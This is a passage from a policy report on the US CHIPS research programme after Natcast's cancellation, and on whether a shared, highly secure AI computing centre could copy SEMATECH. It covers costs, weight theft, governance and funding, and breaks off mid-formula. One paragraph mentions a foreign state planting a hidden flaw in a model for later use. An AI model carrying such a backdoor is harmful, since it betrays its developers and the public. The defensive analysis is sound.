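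The members have little power. Officials must ask them about research priorities but may choose whether to consider their views on investments. The department can change the charter at any time if it notifies the members, and the charter gives them no legal rights and commits no money. DLA Piper found no governing bodies, milestones or specific research subjects in the charter, though the department expected to release more guidance later.

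Direct control has advantages. It removes the department's legal objection to Natcast, which was that Congress had not authorised the corporation, and it lets voters hold elected leaders responsible for the spending. But SEMATECH's members had votes and paid half its costs, and Natcast had trustees from outside the government. The new centre has neither such members nor outside trustees, so it depends more on the judgement of a few officials, who may leave when the administration changes.

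### Who received the money

By mid-July 2026, according to GAO, the department had made three new awards worth $900 million and nine preliminary awards for quantum computing worth about $2 billion. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The department then finalized many of the preliminary awards. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports five on 8 September. Awards to four makers of power chips, which control large electric currents, followed in October, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). The most recent awards went to Atom Computing and Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026) and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization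 of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

| Recipient | Final award, up to | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | New light source for EUV lithography | By July 2026 |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | AI to develop new chipmaking materials | By July 2026 |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments | By July 2026 |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | Quantum computing | September 2026 |
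| D-Wave, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti | $100 million each | Quantum computing | September 2026 |
| Four power-chip companies | $389 million in total | Power chips and materials | October 2026 |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Quantum computing | November 2026 |
| Diraq | $38 million | Quantum computing | November 2026 |

These awards total about $2.2 billion for 14 companies, an average of $157 million each. In late July the department also signed letters of intent to give seven companies another $874 million in exchange for minority stakes, according to Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*. GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, could receive up to $300 million of this, which would bring its total to $675 million. The department has made large awards to young companies such as xLight as well as to established firms.

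### One company or many users

Suppose a prototyping line costs $100 million and 20 start-ups each need it for two weeks a year. One shared line could serve them all. If the department gives the $100 million to one start-up, it can build a line it rarely needs, and the other 19 get nothing. If the department makes ten awards of $10 million, the smallest size it normally considers, none of the start-ups can afford a line. They could pay to use someone else's, but few American facilities offer production-grade machines to outsiders, a gap Natcast was meant to fill.

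Because of the $10 million minimum, a start-up that needs $200,000 of machine time has no obvious way to ask for it unless it joins a larger organisation's proposal. Natcast's $1.2 million award to Texas A&M would have fallen below that minimum. NIST has a separate programme for small businesses, where GAO counted 17 chip-related awards worth $4.8 million in total, an average of about $280,000. In May 2026 officials had not decided whether to offer those companies more funding.

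However, a shared facility would not help every company. xLight, which wants to use a particle accelerator to produce the light for EUV machines, needs equipment that an ordinary research fab does not have. If it succeeds, chipmakers that never received an award could buy better machines. SEMATECH also paid outside toolmakers so that chipmakers could buy better machines, but its members chose the projects and were the likely customers. Even so, GCA, one of those toolmakers, failed for lack of orders. Under the new approach, officials choose the companies, and no group of chipmakers has promised to try the results.

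Seeking a financial return could also lead officials away from research with large spillovers. For example, one $100 million project might earn the company $50 million and save other firms $200 million, while another at the same cost might earn the company $150 million and save others $20 million. The country gains more from the first, but a shareholder gains more from the second, which private investors might have paid for anyway. NIST ranks a research project's contribution to economic and national security above its return to taxpayers, so the risk depends largely on how officials apply the criteria.

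The rules do not exclude shared facilities. Nonprofits and universities can apply, and NIST mentions consortia as possible participants in projects to bring inventions to market. But a nonprofit laboratory has no shares to offer the government. It could promise royalties or part of its fees instead, but that might make the laboratory more expensive for the small firms it was meant to help.

### Speed and the return to taxpayers

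The administration defends the new approach as faster and fairer to taxpayers. Lutnick's deputy, Paul Dabbar, promised a nimble process that would use all the money Congress had provided. The administration can also point out that three years after the CHIPS Act, only one of Natcast's three sites had opened. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, an undated proposal on the site rebuilding.tech, also criticised the original centre as too cautious and too dependent on consensus, although it named access to prototyping lines as one of the main gaps the centre should fill. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) welcomes the broader move from subsidising chip factories to supporting many of the technologies behind AI computing.

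The department signed the $2.2 billion in awards within 15 months of the first call, but paying the companies seems to have taken longer. GAO found that only $16.1 million of the research money had reached awardees, not counting the cancelled Natcast award. That equals the small-business awards plus the $11.3 million that one packaging company received under an older award. So apparently none of it had gone to xLight, SandboxAQ or I-Pulse, although some of GAO's spending figures were several months old.

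Intel is the administration's best example of a return to taxpayers. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake, then worth $8.9 billion, in the company when the department changed the terms of Intel's factory subsidies. By 15 July 2026 the shares were worth $44.6 billion, about four times the budget for the NSTC and the related research programmes. The government had not sold them, so the gain could shrink. One successful stake in a large chipmaker is also weak evidence of how stakes in start-ups will perform, since many start-ups fail.

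Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected Lutnick to speed up companies' product development in return for equity, at the expense of risky, exploratory research. Other sources said he wanted results before the administration ended. One former official was less critical and thought the right approach depended on whether the government wanted to spend the money and leave the rest to industry, or build an institution that would last for decades. Another feared that companies that had worked with Natcast for years would not take part again.

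Some Republicans oppose the equity stakes too. Nazzaro reports that Senator Todd Young, who drafted the bill behind the CHIPS Act, objected to the Intel deal, saying the law was never meant to let the government take large stakes in companies. The new stakes are too small to give the department control of the companies. But they do give it a financial interest in some chip firms but not in their competitors, which could make those competitors reluctant to share their plans with a centre that the department runs.

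### What GAO found in August 2026

GAO calculated that the department had cancelled research awards worth about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, nearly all of it from the Natcast award. The department had spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the $11 billion. Of that, $347.3 million went to NIST's own research and $79.2 million to administration. Most of the rest went to closing Natcast.

NIST's own research continued through the changes and remains the most widely shared part of the programme. Its scientists began 65 projects on measuring and testing chips, and had completed one by May 2026. The work had contributed to 91 publications and 25 new or proposed standards, and NIST set up an online exchange where companies can use the data. A small firm can benefit from a published measurement standard without paying for membership, but it still needs a fab to test a new chip.

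GAO's main criticism was that the department had changed the programme before working out how the new version would meet the law. The charter repeats most of the NSTC's legal duties but gives few details of how the department will carry them out:

| Legal duty | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up the centre with the Defense Department | The charter makes it a member, but officials had not yet contacted it |
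| Include companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | The charter provides for them, but officials had not yet contacted either agency |
| Follow the national chip research strategy | The charter does not mention the strategy |
| Work on four specified technical subjects | The call for proposals covers all four |
| Create an investment fund with private partners | Officials created a way to invest but had not involved private partners |
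| Expand training | No details beyond the wording of the law |

GAO did not conclude that the department was breaking the law, and officials said they planned to involve private investors. But the charter described the centre as a partnership before the department had spoken to its main federal partners. GAO also found that the department's public descriptions of its new awards did not show how they fitted the four programmes Congress had created. A company can do useful chip research under such an award without joining a working consortium.

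GAO recommended that the department produce detailed plans, with timelines, for the NSTC and the advisory committee. It recommended the same for the packaging programme unless the department went ahead with its remaining awards. In a reply dated 22 July 2026, which GAO reproduced, the department agreed with all three recommendations but gave no dates, although GAO wanted it to act within a year.

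On the figures above, roughly half of the $11 billion had no announced recipient by the end of November 2026. That would be enough for the department to build shared facilities as well as invest in companies, if it chose to.

### The other shared programmes

Another shared programme besides Natcast also closed. The Semiconductor Research Corporation lost its $285 million award for an institute on digital twins, which are virtual models of chip production. Engineers update a digital twin with data from the real machine or production line, and can test a change on it before risking real wafers. The group claimed that the method could reduce development and manufacturing costs by more than 35 percent.

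The institute had signed up more than 100 companies and universities and planned seven regional centres and a national online platform. The department had paid the institute $17.3 million before terminating the award in December 2025. The institute closed in February 2026, and the group laid off more than two-thirds of its employees, GAO reports.

The group survived because it had other members and sources of money. In 2026 it started a new research consortium with 21 projects worth more than $13 million, according to the journalist Mark LaPedus. The member companies set its priorities and universities do much of the research. The consortium is a good sign that chip companies will still cooperate without the cancelled award, but $13 million is less than 5 percent of what the institute had expected. The companies chose a smaller programme when federal money stopped, as SEMATECH's members did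 after 1996.

The department had also awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University for new ways to package chips. One awardee received $11.3 million for work completed by April 2025. It then reached further milestones for ten months without being paid, and stopped work in February 2026. The department terminated a second award in April before paying anything, and had paid nothing on the third. By July it had not decided what to do with the remaining two.

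The awardee went unpaid even though it had met its targets, which should worry anyone planning to rely on a government agreement. An agency can end a project by delaying payments, without formally cancelling it. Natcast had a similar problem when the department delayed its approvals.

The Industrial Advisory Committee lapsed in November 2025 when the department did not renew it. The department promised a new and more efficient committee in its reply to GAO. NIST also closed a group it had created in 2024 to help companies share knowledge about chip measurement.

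### Albany opens without Natcast

According to Natcast, Albany's EUV centre for NSTC members began operating on 1 July 2025, eight weeks before Lutnick cancelled its funding. The wider complex continued to expand with the $10 billion that New York State and companies had committed to a separate project. *Technology Clusters and National Power*, a CSIS analysis (Kersten, 2026), attributes the site's value partly to sustained public investment and shared facilities.

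The new project centres on a High NA EUV machine, the newer type that Natcast had planned to offer its members in 2026. The first parts had arrived by July 2026, according to *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* (Hess, 2026). The centre opened on 30 November after the machine had processed its first wafers, the news site Fingerlakes1 reported in *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026). State officials expected partners to be able to start using it after only a few more days of final checks.

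The technology therefore became available roughly on Natcast's schedule. Because the $10 billion came from the state and companies, the site is much less vulnerable to a change of policy in Washington. The state owns the centre and says businesses, universities and research organisations will be able to work there.

Access for small companies is less certain. The partners NY Creates named at the opening included ASML, Tokyo Electron, IBM, Applied Materials and Micron, all large companies.

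## How far does a shared chip laboratory resemble shared secure AI compute?

A shared chip laboratory and shared secure AI compute are most alike in cost and purpose. Few firms can afford the facilities that either requires, and the government has a national security reason to help with both. But SEMATECH's members shared knowledge, which one chipmaker could use without leaving less for the others. AI developers in a shared computing centre would compete for the same processors, and each would have to keep its work secret from the others.

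### Proposals since 2024

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Its lead author, Nevo, later made the most direct proposal for a government facility in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He asks the Defense or Energy Department to start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. The pilots would test equipment and train staff. In an emergency, they could also take in a model whose developer found after training that it needed much stronger protection. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and run by public-private partnerships, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

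Early in 2025 the Institute for Progress suggested leaving ownership of the computing clusters with the companies. In the "special compute zones" it proposed, the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for clusters of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest then running. In return, companies would accept strict security, and federal agencies would help them design sites, vet staff and test the defences. The institute cites the CHIPS Act as a precedent, because companies that took its money for new fabs had to show how they would protect manufacturing secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security, ownership and funding of a possible national project to build AI far more capable than people.

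In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls for a "SEMATECH for AI" that would pay for precompetitive research, share the results widely and close once it had done its job. The article understates what SEMATECH cost Intel, because it gives $17 million as the company's total contribution, while Irwin and Klenow's source gave that as a yearly figure. Frazier wants joint research on subjects such as how to test models, and does not ask for a shared computing centre. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has a related idea, in which companies would lend computing power and models to federally coordinated research on AI security.

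Others have focused on rules that each developer would follow at its own sites. Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe several arrangements, including government-enforced standards and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A nonprofit task force founded in March 2025 produced the draft level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft programme for a July 2026 workshop at NIST included a talk on adapting for AI data centres the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect their weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

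### Where the comparison holds

In 1987 the Defense Science Board feared that American weapons would suffer if Japan overtook the United States in chips. The argument about AI and China is similar. In a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese developers were catching up with the help of subsidised computing and abilities copied from American models. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat these companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

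AI developers also have a reason to spend too little on security that mainly protects the public. They gain little from it, much as chipmakers gained nothing from research that mainly helped their competitors. Nevo gives the example of a hidden flaw that a foreign state plants in a model for use in a future war, and that would cost the developer nothing in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not. A security rule for all developers would reduce that risk without a shared facility, but small developers would still have to find the money to comply.

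The formula F/n + v shows roughly how much developers could save by sharing a building. The figures here are all invented for illustration. Suppose that guards, shielded walls, an isolated network and a staff-vetting office cost $500 million a year, however many developers use the site. Each developer also needs $30 million a year of its own protection and $400 million of computing time.

| Yearly cost to one developer, $ million | Alone | One of five | One of five, with half of the fixed cost subsidised |
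|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security cost | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Its own security | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing time | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 930 | 530 | 480 |

Sharing reduces the developer's security costs by three-quarters but its total costs by only 43 percent, because computing time costs the same either way. The example slightly overstates the saving, since the cost of some protections grows with the number of processors. Thiergart and colleagues, for instance, call for shielded enclosures around the racks that process the most sensitive models, and a larger centre needs more of them.

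A developer that spends $40 billion a year on computing would save the same $400 million, or 1 percent of that spending, and might well prefer to pay for its own security. SEMATECH relied on dues from its large members, but the largest AI developers could easily stay out of a shared centre and leave the smaller ones to split the fixed cost.

### Computing time runs out

When SEMATECH found a better way to maintain a machine, all 14 members could use the method at once. With more members, the same research spending would have helped more companies. Computing time is different, because a dollar buys the same number of calculations however many developers share them.

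Someone therefore has to decide who goes first. Suppose three developers each need the whole centre for 90 days. If they take turns, they finish after 90, 180 and 270 days. If they split the processors equally, and each run takes three times as long as a result, all three finish after 270 days. Nobody finishes later by taking turns, but the last developer gets its model six months after the first. SEMATECH's members had a similar lead over outsiders in getting new machines, but in a computing centre the gap would be between members.

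MOSIS, the shared-wafer service, is a closer match than SEMATECH here. A computing centre could charge for processor hours much as MOSIS charges for space on a wafer. But MOSIS could order more wafers from a commercial fab when demand rose. A computing centre would find it harder to expand, because American AI companies already cannot get enough chips, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

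### A training run makes the product

SEMATECH made no chips for sale, but a training run produces the model that a developer will sell. If the government pays for the computing time, most of the benefit goes to one firm, and its competitors learn nothing. The spillover argument for SEMATECH's subsidy still applies to a shared centre's security, since the public gains when a foreign state fails to steal a dangerous model, but it is much weaker for the computing itself.

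A further problem is that a developer could not serve customers from the level 5 network that Thiergart and colleagues describe, because it has no outside connections. The network suits training and internal work, but to offer the finished model to millions of customers, the developer would have to move the weights to an ordinary data centre with weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, so its best model is worth more inside the company than on sale. A start-up that needs revenue soon would get much less from such a centre, even though start-ups of this kind are the least able to pay for strong security.

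A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee describes how Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models, then used those answers to train their own. A secure training centre would not stop this once the model was on sale.

### Rivals who must stay apart

SEMATECH shared its results mainly through conversation between engineers from competing companies. The level 5 standard requires almost the opposite. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter the secure area without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Machines that hold model weights may run only tested, digitally signed code. A centre with several developers would need these barriers between them as well as around the building.

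Companies already rent computers in the same data centres without seeing each other's work. Amazon, for example, says in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it runs AI training in isolated networks on hardware that supports confidential computing. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so even the computer's operator should not be able to read it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that this can make partnerships easier, because companies worry less about giving knowledge to a competitor.

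But ordinary commercial protection falls short of level 5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on a separate chip to control access to their memory, and that manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Until that changes, tenants would have to trust whoever ran the building. If the government owned it, they would be trusting an organisation that also regulates and buys from them.

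Rival AI developers can still discuss security with each other. The task force behind the level 5 standard includes about 100 technical specialists, some from leading AI developers, and it thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It advises developers to approach chip manufacturers early, because new security features take years to design. The developers could agree on a list of those features without putting their models in one building, much as SEMATECH's members agreed on a standard version of a lithography machine.

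### Several models behind one wall

SEMATECH's members kept many of their best production methods within their own companies, so a thief at its Austin facility would have found only part of what they knew. A shared AI centre, by contrast, would hold several developers' most valuable models.

Suppose five developers protect their models separately, and a hostile state has a 20 percent chance of stealing each one. On average, it steals one model. Now suppose the developers move their models to one better-protected centre, where the state has a 5 percent chance of breaking in and taking all five. The average loss falls to a quarter of a model. But if the separate thefts would have been independent, the chance of losing all five rises from about 0.03 percent to 5 percent.

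That may be a good trade. If one stolen model would give the state most of what it wanted, the chance of any theft matters most, and it falls from 67 to 5 percent. If each further theft did as much harm as the first, the average number of models stolen would matter more. An attacker would also try harder when there is more to steal, but in this example the centre still loses fewer models on average as long as the chance of a break-in stays below 20 percent.

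Barriers inside the centre could make it less likely that one break-in would expose everything. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in separate enclosures and physically limiting how fast data can leave. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the outgoing connection carried 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 231 days to copy them. The limit protects ideas much less, because a few pages describing a better training method would get through in about a second. Guards and technicians serving the whole centre would also work near every tenant's secrets, so one corrupt employee could do more damage than at a single developer's site.

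### The scale of frontier training

Training an advanced model can take less computing than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One participant pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

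The table gives the approximate size of a centre that could complete a training run in 90 days if each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. That rate is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The cost is based on the Institute for Progress's figure of $45,000 per processor for an H100 data centre, and excludes special security.

| Calculations in the training run | Processors needed | Cost to build |
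|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $145 million |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | $14 billion |

The government could afford the option in the middle row, which costs about a fifth of what the Commerce Department awarded Natcast. It would provide much more computing power than the American pilot programme for public AI research. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the pilot's computers to about 5,000 H100s. They would have needed 19 months for one run of 10²⁶ operations.

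But a final training run is a small part of a leading developer's work. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If H100s last four years, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations uses up about $90 million worth of processors and buildings, or 0.2 percent of that yearly spending. Much of the rest presumably goes on experiments and running models for customers. A developer that had automated its research would need to do many of those experiments inside the secure network, so a centre built for one training run at a time would be much too small for it.

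SEMATECH was large for its field, but a public AI centre would be far smaller relative to its industry. Natcast's $7.4 billion award would cover about ten weeks of Anthropic's computing. Five large technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI, according to CNAS. Private investors plan to put more than $100 billion into a data centre campus and its power supply at a single Energy Department site in Kentucky, as reported in w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra* (2026). A public centre of a few billion dollars could protect a handful of important models or serve smaller developers, but it could not host the whole industry's computing.

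### Delays and interruptions

AI processors lose their value quickly. The Institute for Progress spreads their cost over four years, so a $1.4 billion centre that stood idle for its first two years would waste about $700 million. GAO estimates that the Commerce Department's change of plan delayed the NSTC by at least two years. Natcast had planned for an EUV machine in 2024, and the one that opened in Albany in November 2026 was still among the most advanced in the world. AI processors ordered in 2024 would have been about halfway through their useful life by then.

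The leading developers would also pull further ahead during a delay. Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold each year. If that continued, a public centre planned with a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget would have 0.6 percent of it two years later. Better algorithms would offset some of this, because they let the same processors train a more capable model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI to speed up such improvements even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An old centre could therefore stay useful, but its tenants' rivals would also have better algorithms.

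The centre's walls, power supplies and vetting procedures last much longer than its processors, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that it is simpler and cheaper to include security from the start than to add it later. If officials ordered the processors only after finishing the building, a change of government during construction would waste much less.

The damage from losing funding would be harder to limit in the middle of a training run than it was in a SEMATECH project. When SEMATECH cancelled a project, its members kept what they had learned, but a developer whose computing centre closed on day 60 of a 90-day run would have an unfinished model. Developers save copies as they train, so the work would not necessarily be lost. But the developer would have to get a copy out of a building designed to keep weights in, then find thousands of similar processors elsewhere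 while chips were scarce. A rich company could probably do this, with some delay and weaker security. A small company that had joined because it had no other secure site might have to abandon the run.

Access to AI can end abruptly for political reasons. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). A similar decision at a government-owned centre could cut a company off from its own model.

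### Which lessons still apply

SEMATECH's experience, especially with common standards, is most useful for the parts of AI security where developers can share knowledge. AI developers could jointly test hardware, compare methods of vetting staff and warn each other about attacks. They would need an organisation to do this, but not a shared computing centre.

The lesson about building too much too soon applies even more strongly to AI, because unused AI processors would lose value faster than SEMATECH's partly idle fab. Nevo's small pilots are a sensible answer, since they would show how much level 5 security costs and how much it slows work before the government committed tens of billions of dollars. But the pilots would not train models from scratch, so they would reveal little about how rivals share a centre during long training runs.

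Fees and access rules would also matter more than they did at SEMATECH. A chipmaker that could not afford SEMATECH's dues could still make chips and buy the improved machines later. If safety rules required level 5 protection for the most capable models, a developer without access to a secure centre might be unable to train such a model. Low membership fees like Natcast's would not solve this, because most of the cost would be computing time.

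SEMATECH's survival after its federal subsidy ended is a much weaker precedent for a shared computing centre. Its members kept paying partly because each got the results of a programme many times larger than its own dues. Members of a computing centre would save on security but still pay the full cost of their own computing, and the largest developers would have little reason to join. A centre for smaller developers would therefore probably need either public money for as long as it operated or a large and reliable customer. Nevo suggests that the pilots could also run sensitive work for government agencies, which would give them at least one such customer.

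## How could a shared AI compute programme limit capture and sudden loss of funding?

No design can make a future government keep paying for a shared AI computing centre, but a good one could make closure slower and less damaging, mainly by using an operator whose legal standing is secure and by setting aside enough money to finish any training run already under way. Charging for security in proportion to computing time would help small developers more than low membership fees would. Public AI computing programmes in the United States have already tried some of these arrangements, but those programmes mainly serve university researchers.

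### Public AI computing in 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models that companies, universities and government agencies provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

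NSF counts more than 25 private partners in NAIRR, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 it announced a five-year, $35 million award to the University of California's San Diego Supercomputer Center to coordinate the partners and help users. The award does not pay for computers, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals. NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) from AAU, an association of research universities. The award's $7 million a year is 1 percent of that. How much computing NAIRR can offer therefore depends on its partners.

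New York's Empire AI serves researchers at ten universities and research institutes. Its first system, which opened in 2024 with help from the Simons Foundation, a private charity, has supported more than 130 projects. A second system, which cost $40 million, was fully online by August 2026, with more than 300 projects waiting to use it, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). At $45,000 per processor, the Institute for Progress's figure for an H100 data centre, $40 million would pay for about 890 processors, which would need almost 11 months for a training run of 10²⁵ calculations. Newer processors would be faster, but the system is still tiny beside those of leading AI developers.

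Empire AI's funding has grown. By mid-2025 it had more than $500 million, including up to $340 million from the state's capital budget, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). Its permanent building is taking longer. In August 2026 the governor's office expected completion by the end of 2027, but University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) says the facility should be operating in late summer 2028. Installing and testing the computers may account for some of the difference.

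California's CalCompute is still only a plan. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, provides for a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, takes effect only once the legislature provides money. The legislature had not done so, according to *Primary Documents*, a guide by the advocacy group California Compute. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that a budget review in May left CalCompute out. An independent group then brought together researchers from seven California universities and other organisations to prepare a report, due by 1 January 2027.

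NSF and the two states present these programmes as research resources, and their announcements do not claim special protection against foreign intelligence services. A Senate bill on NAIRR, summarised by Congress Docket, would require users to follow federal research security rules and exclude anyone working for certain foreign countries. These rules would limit who can apply for computing time but would not stop a spy from breaking into the computers.

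### Who should run the centre

The table compares four arrangements that would avoid the objection to Natcast under the Government Corporation Control Act.

| Who runs the centre | Position under the Act | What a new administration could do |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | No corporation, so no violation | Redesign the programme, within the limits of any statute |
| An existing contractor at a federal laboratory | Lawful, because the agency did not create the contractor | Replace the contractor, or stop the work |
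| A corporation that a statute authorises | Lawful, because Congress gave permission | Ask Congress to cut its money or abolish it |
| A state or its universities | The Act applies only to federal agencies | Withdraw federal grants, but not state money |

An agency is the simplest choice, and elected leaders can hold its officials responsible. The Senate bill would use this form for NAIRR, with an NSF office that would prepare the budget, set policies, assign some tasks by competition and report to the public every year. A later administration could not lawfully ignore such a statute, but it could still change a great deal, as the Commerce Department did with the NSTC.

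NAIRR does not yet have that protection. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the programme in law, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. By September the committee vote was still the latest action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). A separate draft federal AI law also covers NAIRR but would override state AI laws for three years, and a group of House Democrats working on AI declined to support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Including NAIRR in this disputed bill could delay its establishment in law.

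At most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the government owns the site and a university or company runs it under contract. Many are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category for long-term research that ordinary contractors could not do as well. The University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, worked closely with the department to choose a new director in 2026, according to minutes of the UC Regents (2026). The government therefore had some influence over who would lead the laboratory without running it.

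Federal rules limit the agreement behind such a centre to five years at a time, although the agency can renew it. A new administration could therefore often replace the operator within one term. But the government would keep the buildings and computers, and most of a laboratory's staff normally stay when the contractor changes. Nearly all of Natcast's employees, by contrast, lost their jobs when it closed. The main drawback is that a contractor may have its own research interests, or close ties to one of the AI companies competing for computing time.

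NSF's award for NAIRR also went to an existing institution, which avoids the main legal objection to Natcast. But a long-established institution can also lose its award, as the Semiconductor Research Corporation did.

Congress could instead authorise a new corporation and write its duties, board and notice period into law. A president could not abolish such a corporation alone, but Congress could still stop funding it. A 1967 statute authorised the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, and Congress funded it two years in advance. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, at the president's request, and the corporation soon announced that it would close.

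State programmes are less exposed to federal decisions, but a state can also leave its own programme unfunded, as CalCompute shows. Combining funding sources reduces the risk that one decision will end a programme. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, an approach that New York's governor said followed Empire AI's example. But a state would probably struggle to protect a centre against foreign spies without federal help, because federal agencies control security clearances and much of the intelligence about attackers.

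An existing contractor at a federal laboratory seems the best starting point for a secure centre. This avoids creating a new corporation, and some of these laboratories already have guarded sites and vetted staff. A statute would still be worth seeking, because it could protect the developers' access no matter which contractor ran the centre.

### Where the money comes from

The Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, a 56.9 percent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress provided $8.75 billion, only 3 percent less than the year before, AAU notes. The administration then asked for $3.96 billion for fiscal 2027, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. Yearly funding survived one attempt at a deep cut because Congress disagreed with the president,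 but a developer planning a training run two years ahead could not be sure that a compute centre funded this way would still be open.

Multi-year funding removes some of that uncertainty, but Natcast's experience shows that it helps only if the operator can spend the money without waiting for new approvals. An agreement could require officials to release each payment once an independent tester confirmed that the centre had delivered an agreed number of processor hours and passed its security tests. Officials would then have fewer chances to delay payment, but the operator might neglect anything the tester did not check.

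Users who match public funding have a reason to watch costs. *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (Rochester Beacon, 2025) reports that New York planned to combine $90 million of state money with $50 million from new Empire AI members and $25 million in operating funds from the State University of New York over ten years. The two contributions equal 83 percent of the state's, but the university is itself a state institution. The new members' $50 million alone is a 56 percent match.

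Three institutions joined Empire AI in that round, so the planned $50 million averages about $17 million each. A small college could not pay that much, just as many small chipmakers could not pay SEMATECH's minimum dues. The state also expanded access for researchers at four campuses of its own university, and an AI programme could sponsor small developers in a similar way.

Large companies can match government funding much more easily than small ones. In one project to develop open AI models for science, NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Nvidia's contribution roughly doubled the money available, but the company sells AI processors and can gain when researchers use them. If a government pays only for what large companies will match, those companies will strongly influence what it supports.

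A company that donates computing can stop, and a start-up would be reluctant to train a valuable model on computers belonging to OpenAI or Microsoft. The draft federal AI law would let NAIRR accept gifts of cash as well as services and property. Cash would leave NAIRR more independent, because it could choose its own supplier.

Another proposal would tax a related activity. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop. The agency wants CalCompute to give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems. If developers paid $200 million a year in such fees, a 5 percent surcharge would raise $10 million, enough for about 220 processors at $45,000 each. This income would depend less on the yearly budget, but it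 would fall whenever developers spent less on verification.

### A subsidy that falls as users arrive

A planned taper is usually a list of dates, but the need for a subsidy depends on how many users share the bill. Suppose security costs F a year and each of n developers can afford to pay c towards it. The government then has to pay

F − cn

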